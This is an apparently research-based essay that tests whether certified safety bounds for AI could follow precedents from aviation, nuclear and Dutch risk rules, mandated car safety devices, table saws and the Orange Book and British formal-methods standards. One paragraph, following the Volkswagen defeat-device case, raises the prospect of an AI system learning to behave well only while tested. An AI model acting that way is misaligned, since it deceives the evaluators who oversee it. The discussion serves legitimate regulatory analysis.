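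Aviation is famous for its performance standard, but it regulates software with something much closer to a management-based rule. This complicates the use of aviation as a precedent for certifying AI, since a neural network is software. A regulator who copied the FAA would ask the developer for evidence about how it built the network rather than for a failure rate.

Guaranteed-safe AI offers a possible answer, which is to prove how the network behaves. In the water tank example, the verifier had proved how the network would respond to every reading, so only the sensor and the valve needed failure rates. Aviation also assigns failure rates to hardware but not to software, for which it relies on development records. DO-178C already lets manufacturers replace some software tests with mathematical proofs. This approach depends on being able to prove the right property of the network, which is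 far easier for a pump controller than for a chatbot.

### Goals for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, on the recommendation of a presidential commission. It issued a first policy statement in 1983, evaluated it, and published the final version in 1986. That version says a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans at the time had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal limits the added risk to about 5 in 10 million per year.

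The NRC later adopted a subsidiary benchmark, which is better known, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It is easier to use because the analysis can stop at damage to the fuel. To calculate deaths, the analyst must also predict how well the containment building will hold, where the wind will carry the radioactive material and how quickly people will leave.

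*Affirmative safety* presents both figures as requirements: nuclear plants "must keep" the risk of death below 0.1 percent, and reactor designs "must show" that core damage is rarer than 1 in 10,000 years. A footnote explains that the 0.1 percent is a share of other risks, but it doesn't mention that the goal is non-binding. Travers (2001), then head of the NRC's staff, told the Commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy statement "was not a regulation". He wrote that it mainly influenced the staff's guidelines for *backfits*, which are changes that the NRC requires at existing plants.

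The NRC's numerical safety goals were intended to express how safe a reactor should be, but they can also protect its owner from further demands. Before requiring a change that isn't needed for adequate protection of the public, the NRC must show that the change would improve safety substantially and justify its cost. The staff use the goals to help them decide whether it would, and a proposal can fail at that stage if it would reduce the risk of core damage by too little.

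A plant's owner does not break the law merely because the plant exceeds the core-damage figure. Companies that want approval for a new reactor design must submit a probabilistic risk assessment and its results, but the regulation sets no threshold that the results must meet. The binding rules mostly concern things an inspector can examine directly, such as emergency cooling, containment and operator training.

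### A Dutch limit that binds

The Netherlands went further with its External Safety (Establishments) Decree of 2004, which set a binding limit of 1 in a million per year on the risk of death at any home, school or hospital near a hazardous plant. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, the same figure was only a target that authorities could exceed for good reasons. A reform of Dutch environmental law that took effect in 2024 kept the binding limit.

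The limit mainly binds public authorities. A municipality may not approve new homes where the calculated risk is above 1 in a million, and a licensing authority may not permit a plant that would put existing homes above that level. This neatly solves the problem of sanctions, because a court can annul the permit without waiting for an accident or for proof that a company behaved badly.

The decree also made the risk easier to calculate by defining it for an imaginary person who stays in one place all year, day and night, with no protection. This generally overstates the risk to real people, who go to work and close their windows, but it avoids arguments about how much time a particular family spends at home.

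The Netherlands made its limit on individual risk binding, but not its standard for accidents that kill many people at once, the kind of risk that worries people most about AI. That standard was a curve like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI. It set a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100 and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. An authority could exceed the curve if it explained why, which left the decision to political judgment.

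### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A binding number is fair only if competent analysts would arrive at roughly the same one. The European project ASSURANCE tested this by having seven teams from different countries each analyse the risk of the same ammonia storage facility. The organisers compared the results, then broke the analyses into smaller parts and set further case studies to find out why the results differed.

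*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' frequency estimates for some accidents were orders of magnitude apart. Their estimates of the consequences also differed widely. The results varied because the teams used different data, assumptions and calculation methods.

The teams that used probabilities largely agreed about which accidents mattered most, even though they disagreed about how likely those accidents were. This kind of risk analysis may therefore be a good way to decide what to fix first. But a legal limit depends on the probabilities themselves. If one team put the yearly risk at a house near the plant at 1 in 300,000 and another put it at 1 in 30 million, the Dutch limit would forbid the house under the first estimate and allow it under the second.

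Aviation has similar discrepancies. The FAA publishes a table of standard probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. The table has two values for the probability that a flight gets slow or steep enough to need a stall warning, and one is 2,500 times the other. The higher value, 1 in 100 flights, comes from observations in service, and the lower, 4 in a million, comes from a Dutch research centre.

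The Dutch government dealt with the problem by prescribing the method. Analysts must use the computer program Safeti-NL and follow an official manual that includes standard failure frequencies. The FAA's table is a milder version of the same idea. With a prescribed method, two analysts should get nearly the same answer, and a company can't pick a consultant for more convenient assumptions. The answer may still be wrong, but the error will be the same for everyone, and the government can correct the method for all plants at once.

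This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because a proof checker would not have settled the disagreement over the ammonia. Each of the seven teams could have produced a valid certificate for its own model. A regulator who wants comparable bounds for grid controllers may have to choose the world model itself, or at least set its most important assumptions. Doing so would take a lot of work and make the regulator partly responsible when the model proved wrong.

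### A car that recognised its test

Experts could not measure the risk from ammonia. Car emissions are easy to measure, yet Volkswagen evaded the American limits for years. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A test was easy to recognise because the wheels turn on a test bench but nobody steers, and the speed follows a published schedule. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

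On paper, this rule met the conditions for enforceability very well. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the cars with a measurement that Volkswagen had not prepared for. They put portable equipment in the cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found emissions far above the limit. The authorities investigated, and Volkswagen eventually admitted what it had done. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

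Bengio's worry that an AI system might behave well only while it is being tested is a version of the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the deception themselves, but an AI system might learn it without anyone intending it. A proof has an advantage here, provided that the certified software is the software in use. If the verifier shows that a controller is safe for every possible input, it is safe whether or not it can recognise a test.

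The remedy that worked for cars is less useful for AI catastrophes, because they are too rare for anyone to detect a breach by measuring how often they occur.

### What carries over to AI

In aviation, nuclear power and Dutch planning, a company must supply evidence of safety and get permission before it starts, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for high-risk AI. This requirement probably helps enforcement more than the numerical limit does. The FAA also advises manufacturers to agree on the method of analysis early, which settles many arguments before either side has a result to defend.

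An AI law could follow the American pattern by stating the duty in words and putting a certified bound in guidance as one accepted way of meeting it. Guidance is easier to revise, which is why Bombardier and Garmin asked the FAA to keep even its definitions out of the 2024 rule. The FAA refused, but it left the one-in-a-billion figure in guidance. The disadvantage is that a developer who failed to meet the bound could argue that it had met the duty some other way. The Dutch pattern rules out that argument, but it requires a government confident enough in a method of calculation to prescribe it.

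Either pattern would be harder to apply to AI, mainly because AI has so little operating experience to check the numbers against. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. If faulty systems caused fatal accidents much more often than once in 10 million hours, the accident record would soon show it, even though nobody could check the one-in-a-billion figure for each separate failure. Manufacturers can also point to the service history of similar parts on earlier aircraft.

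Nuclear power has much less operating data, and the data are not reassuring. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered a core meltdown, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of those were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the reactors' cooling. The world's reactors differ in design and many were never subject to American rules, so this record doesn't refute the NRC's benchmark for any particular plant. But it suggests that a calculated rate can be far off when one event can disable several safeguards at once.

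There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, and developers often replace a model within months, before one can accumulate. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, and the FAA expects the manufacturer to at least assess whether the safety analysis still holds after any modification. An AI developer that retrained its system every few weeks would have to repeat that assessment each time.

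Deliberate misuse also weakens the aviation precedent for AI. Under the FAA's guidance, manufacturers have to consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. People who want to misuse an AI system will look for its weakest point and tell others when they find it, so past failures are a poor guide to how often it will fail next year. The precedent is strongest for systems such as an AI controller in a closed industrial plant, which is largely free of this problem and whose sensors and valves have their own service records.

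## Evidence from safety devices that regulators made compulsory

The aviation and nuclear rules are evidence of how a numerical limit works once it exists. They are less useful for judging premise 4, the claim that a working certified system would stop industry from arguing that compliance is impossible. Catalytic converters, airbags and table saws can test that claim, because in each case someone built a safer product and the government had to decide whether to require it.

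A *technology-forcing rule* demands a result that no available product yet achieves, whereas in the guaranteed-safe argument the product comes before the rule. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes such rules as a way to make companies bear costs that their products impose on others. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007), which compares airbags and emission controls, explains that a technology-forcing rule may set a performance standard or specify a technology that engineers have not finished developing.

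### California waits for a working device

In the 1960s, California tried waiting until a product was available before making it compulsory. Car exhaust was a major cause of smog in the south of the state, and one promising remedy was the catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into harmless gases. In 1963 the legislature passed a law that allowed the state to make exhaust controls compulsory on new cars within a year of certifying that practical ones were available at a reasonable cost.

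According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, the carmakers told the state in March 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit them for the 1966 model year.

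This is strong evidence for premise 4. The carmakers' engineers are unlikely to have sped up their work by a whole year between March and August, so the certificates probably changed what the companies were willing to promise. The suppliers gained nothing, though, because the carmakers met the limit without the certified devices that had shown it was achievable. They adjusted the spark timing and the fuel mixture, and most of them added an air pump. Only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, and the others cost about the same.

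### A law that came before the product

The federal government had also been waiting for technology, because the laws of the 1960s let officials set emission limits only as strict as existing technology allowed. The health secretary complained in 1967 that the technology "tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The case was settled. Whether or not the allegation was true, a rule that applies only once a product exists gives the companies it would bind a reason not to develop that product. Someone else has to develop it, such as California's independent suppliers or, for certified AI, a public funder like ARIA.

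Nobody could count on customers to demand cleaner cars either, because most of the benefit goes to other people. In 1970 the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for them, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

Congress therefore set the limits first. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. The hydrocarbon limit was to fall from 4.1 to 0.41 grams per mile and the carbon monoxide limit from 34 to 3.4 grams per mile, and cars had to meet the new limits for their first 50,000 miles. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later.

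The law allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could do so only if the suspension was essential to the public interest, the companies had tried in good faith to meet the limits and the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences would independently study whether the technology was available. Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in 1972. The EPA refused, and four of them challenged the decision in court.

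### What the court required on feasibility

The EPA had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The agency nevertheless predicted that the companies could comply. It estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a *deterioration factor*.

For Ford's cars, the EPA's average deterioration factor for hydrocarbons was 0.80, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's, nearly twice the limit. The EPA assumed that owners would replace the converter once, but it never explained why there would be no deterioration.

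The EPA's prediction for General Motors was even weaker. The company had done little testing of the most promising type of converter, so the EPA took the emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and applied the efficiency of converters tested mainly on Fords.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) held that the EPA could count technology as "available" if it predicted that known technology would be ready in time, and rejected the carmakers' claim that it had to exist already. But the companies had produced test results showing that their cars failed, and to override those results with a prediction, the EPA had to make a reasoned case that its method was reliable. The EPA had left too many assumptions unexplained and given no margin of error.

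Leventhal also compared the harm of wrongly granting a one-year delay with the harm of wrongly refusing it. The Academy expected a delay to have only a small effect on total emissions. Wrongly refusing one could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. It could also punish Ford, which seemed to have made more progress than General Motors. If Ford retooled and the government then relaxed the limit because General Motors could not meet it, Ford would be left with the less attractive cars, because cars with stronger emission controls drove worse.

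A standard could be feasible even if it forced the industry to offer fewer models and engines, as long as the industry could satisfy the basic demand for new cars. Leventhal wrote that the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air. He sent the case back to the EPA for a new decision within 60 days and suggested interim limits. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess engine tests. He wanted the agency to let the parties challenge its methods before it decided.

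The ruling interprets one clause of one statute, but its reasoning would be a problem for any regulator who relies on a calculated figure. Measurements of real cars are better evidence than a prediction built on unexplained assumptions, and a regulator who can point to a working product does not need to predict. If a few ordinary cars had passed after 50,000 miles, the companies could hardly have shown that the technology was unavailable. The lack of a proven product was the weak point in the government's case, which supports premise 4.

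### How the deadlines moved

Later in 1973 the EPA set milder interim limits for 1975, but most new cars in 1975 still had converters. Lead ruins the catalyst, so these cars needed unleaded petrol, a problem no carmaker could have solved alone. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, the EPA brought in rules from 1974 requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters.

In 1977 Congress postponed the 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1981 and relaxed it from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

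The last change is awkward for premise 4, because a car had already met the original limit. The first converters did not remove nitrogen oxides. A *three-way converter* removes all three pollutants, but it needs an oxygen sensor and close control of the fuel mixture. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called it "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo with a three-way converter was certified as meeting all the original limits, and Volvo began selling such cars in California. Dexter attributes this to competition. Rising wages in Sweden and a strong krona were hurting Volvo's American sales, and the company hoped better technology would protect them.

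Congress relaxed the limit a year after Volvo had shown that a car could meet it. But Volvo's system was for four-cylinder engines, and by September 1978 nobody had adapted it to engines with six or eight cylinders, so American companies could still say that no one had met the limit in cars like many of theirs. The technology did spread, and General Motors planned to put three-way converters in all its 1981 cars. The law led to cleaner cars, but about five years late and with a weaker limit on one pollutant.

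### Airbags

The airbag rule also began as technology forcing. The government had required seat belts in new cars since the late 1960s, but only 25 to 30 percent of motorists were known to wear them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring *passive restraints*, which protect people without any action on their part. The proposed test used a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. Carmakers introduced the first airbag systems by 1973.

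By 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, accepted that passive restraints were technologically and economically feasible. He suspended the requirement anyway because he expected the public to resist. Drivers had recently rebelled against the *ignition interlock*, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants fastened their belts, and Congress had banned regulators from requiring it.

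His successor reversed the decision in 1977. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, had substantial experience with the devices on the road, and it estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The new rule would cover all new cars by the 1984 model year. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which were fixed to the door and closed around the occupant. NHTSA expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags.

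By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and would give no protection once detached. Under a new administration, NHTSA decided that the rule might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion, and cancelled it. The insurance company State Farm and an association of insurers sued.

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that NHTSA's cancellation of the rule was arbitrary. The agency had judged airbags effective and worth their cost, and it still believed that they worked. It objected to detachable belts, and the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them or to require airbags. Because NHTSA had not written one sentence about an airbags-only rule, the Court held that it could not abandon the existing rule "without any consideration whatsoever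 of an airbags-only requirement".

White kept the holding narrow. An agency doesn't have to discuss every possible alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already an approved way of meeting the existing rule. It did not have to require them, and could still cancel the rule if it gave adequate reasons. White also required a fuller explanation for cancelling a rule than for never making one. The decision therefore gives much more help to someone using a proven technology to defend a rule already in force than to someone who wants a first rule.

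Airbags remained optional after the victory. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that again let carmakers choose automatic belts instead. The rule would have lapsed if enough states had required people to wear seat belts. Congress ended the choice in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, which required airbags in new cars from September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

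Carmakers fiercely opposed both the emission limits and the passive-restraint rule, but converters spread much faster than passive restraints. Gerard and Lave point to how the agencies implemented the rules. In an earlier version of their argument, which Lee and colleagues summarise, they said that the EPA's threats were more credible because it depended on Congress for delays, while NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues think this neglects the technology, since carmakers and suppliers had to develop complex systems together and continue that work after introducing a first version. Both explanations may be right.

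### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

The table saw is the closest match to the guaranteed-safe argument, because the safer product existed before anyone proposed requiring it. SawStop's device dates from 1999. It detects electrically when a person touches the blade, then stops the blade and pulls it below the table. A saw with the device does the same work as an ordinary saw, so it can replace one directly.

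Table saw blades injure an estimated 54,850 Americans a year. These injuries include an estimated 4,000 amputations, or about 11 a day. The National Consumers League, which campaigned for the rule, puts the cost to society at more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

Three people from SawStop, including its founder Stephen Gass, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a rule on table saws in April 2003. The commission did not open a rulemaking until 2011, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (CPSC, 2023). It proposed a standard in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. In the 2017 test, a probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres.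 Enforcement would have been fairly easy because the proposal specified both a threshold and a way to measure it.

Manufacturers could oppose the rule without claiming that the device was impossible. In *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the Power Tool Institute says that the cost of table saws would more than double and that some companies might leave the market. It also argues that voluntary standards are already making saws safer, and that the law requires the CPSC to rely on such standards where they are adequate. In 2017 the CPSC had preliminarily concluded that the voluntary requirement for a blade guard was not adequate.

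In 2023 a CPSC commissioner who voted against the revised proposal feared that the rule would create a monopoly, because the petitioner held more than 100 patents related to the technology and nobody knew on what terms, if any, it would license them. This objection was serious, and an AI regulator would face it too if only one company could supply a certified bound for some kind of AI system. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, called the analysis of the rule's effect on small firms deficient.

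The rule was still expected to take effect soon when President Trump removed three Democratic commissioners from the CPSC in May 2025. An appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reported. In August 2025 the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that the commission would drop the table-saw rule along with several others. He objected to unnecessary costs, reduced consumer choice and rules that give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. SawStop had belonged to a German company, Tooltechnic Systems, since 2017.

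The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) followed on 29 September, 22 years after the petition. The commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it no longer intended to issue a final rule. NHTSA could hardly have justified cancelling the airbag rule that way, but the CPSC had only proposed a rule, so it probably did not owe the fuller explanation that White required.

### When a mandate succeeded

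The cases compare as follows, with California separate because it used the opposite order from the 1970 Act:

| Case | Did a working product come first? | Who had verified it? | Could it replace the old product in the same use? | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California exhaust controls, 1964 | Yes | The state | Yes | Carmakers, who wanted more time | Controls a year earlier than the carmakers had offered, by other means |
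| Federal emission limits, 1970 | No | Nobody, at the required level | Not yet | Carmakers | Converters on most cars in 1975, full limits late and partly weakened |
| Airbags | Not in 1969, but yes by 1977 | NHTSA, from experience on the road | Yes | Carmakers, then NHTSA itself | Compulsory by statute from 1997 |
| Table saws | Yes | The inventor, and CPSC staff accepted how it worked | Yes, at a higher price | Toolmakers, some commissioners, the Federal Trade Commission | No rule |

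Proof that a device worked was neither necessary nor sufficient for a mandate. Congress required the 90 percent cut in car emissions before any device had been shown to achieve it, and the table-saw rule failed even though the device had been shown to work. In the converter case, the best-known success, the mandate came before the proof, whereas the guaranteed-safe argument puts the proof first. The case is therefore better evidence for setting a hard target than for waiting until someone has met it, though it doesn't settle whether such a target would work for general-purpose AI.

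The successful mandates had other advantages. For catalytic converters, Congress had written numerical limits and deadlines into a statute, so the agency could not just drop them. Independent catalyst makers wanted to sell the technology, and the government changed the fuel it depended on. The airbag rule survived its cancellation partly because it was already law and partly because insurance companies had the money and the motive to sue. SawStop also had a motive to push for a rule, but its support became an argument against the rule because the company owned the patents. Three products are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most.

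The evidence better supports a narrower version of premise 4, that a working product weakens the claim that a rule is impossible to meet. After California certified devices made by other companies, carmakers found they could comply a year sooner. The federal government had no such product to show in 1973 and lost in court. But opponents can still argue that a rule is too expensive, that the public will hate it or that it favours one company. Those arguments kept airbags optional for years and defeated the table-saw rule. A certified AI system might therefore overcome the objection that regulation is impossible without overcoming the others.

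### Safer products that changed nothing

Even this modest conclusion rests on a biased sample. Historians write about converters because they changed the car industry, and lawyers study airbags because they produced a famous judgment. To support the claim that technology forcing generally drives innovation, Lee and colleagues cite substitutes for ozone-destroying gases and equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke. Both are real successes, but that is why people remember them.

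The distortion can be large. Suppose inventors produce 100 safer devices and regulators make 10 of them compulsory. If a researcher later hears of nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, the share made compulsory will appear to be 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

The notice that ended the table-saw rule also withdrew three other proposals, on the stability of off-road vehicles, debris that pierces them and gas in aerosol dusters. The first of these rulemakings had begun in 2009. In 2022, the CPSC issued a standard for window blinds, whose cords can strangle children. The standard went further than the industry's voluntary one, but a federal appeals court struck it down because of a flawed cost-benefit analysis, as Legal Newsline reported in *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children’s lives*.

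A fair test of premise 4 would take every safety petition that an agency received in a past year, select those for which a working product already existed, and count how many led to a stricter rule. Without such a count, nobody knows how often a proven safer product has that effect. The table-saw petition suggests that the rate may be low, since it was supported by a working device, a clear test and evidence of thousands of amputations a year.

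## Evidence from rules that demanded mathematically verified software

Governments can test a catalytic converter by running an engine and an airbag by crashing a car. A rule built on certified bounds would also require a proof. The closest precedents available are standards that the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence wrote in the 1980s and 1990s, which called for mathematically verified designs or software. These standards required proof that a system met its specification, but not a bound on the probability of harm. Both governments later abandoned them. Proof has been more successful in railway signalling and aviation, where it is mostly optional.

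### The Orange Book's top class

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once. The US armed forces wanted to keep top-secret files on machines that people with lower clearances also used, but nobody could show that a machine would keep those people from reading the files. Expert teams that tried to break into existing systems always succeeded. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems wasted $100 million a year.

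In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book, and reissued them in 1985. The classes ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. An A1 system had the same security functions as a B3 system, but its developer also had to verify the design formally.

The developer started from a mathematical model of what "secure" meant. The usual model, called Bell–LaPadula, has two main rules. Users may not read files above their clearance, and a program that handles secret files may not write to less secret ones, because it could copy secrets into them. The developer then described the system's design in mathematical notation and used an approved proof tool, with some informal argument, to show that the design obeyed the model.

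*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that nobody had to prove that the finished program followed the design. Drafts of the criteria had included a class A2, which would have required verification of the program itself. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that the final version replaced this class with a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1". In the early 1980s a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of a program per working day, and fewer than 200 people could do the work. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have taken one specialist roughly 7 to 20 years.

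Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built a leading proof tool, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof" because a program might not follow its verified design. Peter Neumann, another computer security researcher, thought the compromise was sensible. He argued that a proof about the program is useless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone finished such a proof, the vendor would be selling a version three or four releases later.

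Experience gave both sides some support. At one contractor, the programmers changed the code without updating the detailed specification, so the verifiers derived their formal specification from the code. Such a specification is likely to reproduce the program's mistakes. But when the same contractor later trained the two teams together, the verifiers found many problems early just by reading the designs and the code.

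The model also left out some ways for secrets to leak. Suppose a top-secret program keeps the processor busy until noon, and a program with a lower clearance notes when its own turn begins. The first program can send a message by choosing when to stop, without writing to any file. Developers found that they couldn't remove all such *covert channels* without badly slowing the machine, so they settled for limiting how fast the channels could carry information. This is another case of an incomplete world model, and here an adversary would be looking for whatever the model omitted.

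### Why so few products reached A1

The government's evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, according to Lipner, who counts new versions of the same product separately. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1.

Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, was the first system to reach A1, in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began development in 1984 and reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

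Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major American computer maker, came close to a third with a security kernel for its VAX computers. A security kernel is a small core of software that controls all access to data. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes how DEC's kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer and kept them apart, so that customers could continue using DEC's standard operating systems. The company had a prototype by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, though they had never finished the formal specification.

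DEC cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that too few customers would buy it. By then the computers it ran on were slower and more expensive than DEC's newer models, and many customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. To save time, the developers had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. American export controls would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

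Honeywell's sales support Lipner's account, though he has an obvious reason to blame the market for a product he cancelled. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which verification and evaluation made secure systems late and expensive, so buyers chose newer and less secure ones, which left fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Government agencies behaved like other buyers. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's informants recalled tenders that seemed to demand strong security until officials waived or weakened the requirement. The Orange Book's higher classes were designed to stop people from reading records, but banks mostly wanted to prevent alterations.

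The Orange Book was a weak mandate for its highest class, A1, because it defined the class but did not require agencies to buy A1 systems. In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that handled national-security information to use class C2 systems. The number of C2 evaluations then grew, because vendors could reach that class by adapting products they already sold.

This is poor evidence for premise 4, the claim that a working certified system makes a stricter rule easier to pass. A1 was known to be achievable from 1985 onwards, yet the government required only C2, which is four classes below A1 and needed no formal proof.

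### A British standard that required proof

The Ministry of Defence went further with its own suppliers. In April 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether a planned standard, 00-55, would require safety-critical software to be developed with *formal methods*, which are mathematically precise ways of specifying software and reasoning about it. The minister replied that consultation would determine how far they would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft standard that followed in May required developers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally.

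*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. Jones and Thomas are computer scientists who favour formal methods, and Thomas co-founded Praxis, a company that sold them. Even so, their history shows why a supplier might object, since few engineers had the right training and the methods required a lot of work before a client saw any benefit.

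The ministry issued 00-55 anyway, as an interim standard, in April 1991. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) described it as mandating formal methods in "a large, influential UK industrial sector". The first system built to try to meet all of the standard's requirements was SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely land or take off. Its developers later reported that proofs about the specification had found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing.

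The full 1997 standard, 00-55, kept the requirement, but the ministry later moved its main safety rules into a companion standard, 00-56, which gave developers more freedom in how to argue that software was safe. Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, says developers often kept using the 1997 version when no civilian standard fitted. The third issue of 00-55 recommended civilian standards instead.

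The ministry's policy had always been to prefer international standards, and in 1989 it said it was writing its own only because no adequate one existed. The main international standard that emerged, IEC 61508, covers many kinds of electronic safety systems. For continuous control of the most critical functions, it allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It recommends formal methods for the software at that level but doesn't require them. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory. Industry had failed to stop the British rule, but the ministry eventually deferred to standards like IEC 61508.

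Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable emergency shutdown system. Westinghouse, an American company, had written about 100,000 lines of code for the system without a formal specification, and the British nuclear regulator decided that the code needed formal verification. From 1989 to 1993, a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the written specifications into mathematics by hand and compared the code with them. This gave the regulator at least much of the proof it wanted. The work cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. A review for the plant's owner attributed much of the cost to the late start, since nobody had planned for verification during the design.

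### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

In the 1980s, researchers at the Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses. According to one advertisement, it was the first chip on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that it met that specification. NASA paid for an independent review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, in which Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that the chip had not been formally verified.

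The designers had described VIPER at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do, the bottom level listed the logic gates, and two levels lay between. A complete proof had to connect the top to the bottom, and none of the attempts did:

- Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, proved by machine that the second level matched the top. The proof took six months and more than a million steps. But the designers had created the second level only for the purposes of proof, and nobody connected it to the levels below.
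- Cohn then tried to connect the third level directly to the top. She worked out what the third level would do for each kind of instruction but never finished proving that the results matched.
- The designers compared the gates with the third level by simulating more than 6,000 patterns of inputs, without proving that the patterns covered every case. They checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate 4-bit slices.

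One of the designers had earlier proved the first step by hand. Cohn's machine-checked proof exposed errors in the second-level description that the designer had used, which made the designer's proof invalid. This is a good argument for the proof certificates that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want. However, no certificate existed for the whole chain, so a regulator that asked for one could not have checked it.

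A certificate would have helped less with another gap. The top-level specification left out what happens when the chip is reset or its memory fails to respond, although the real chip had safety features for some of these events. Even a complete proof would not have covered them, and only a person reading the specification would have noticed the omission.

John Kershaw, who led the project, wrote the foreword to the review. He remained confident that the design was correct, based on informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. But he accepted that claiming a proof of any physical device was "not justified in strictly mathematical terms".

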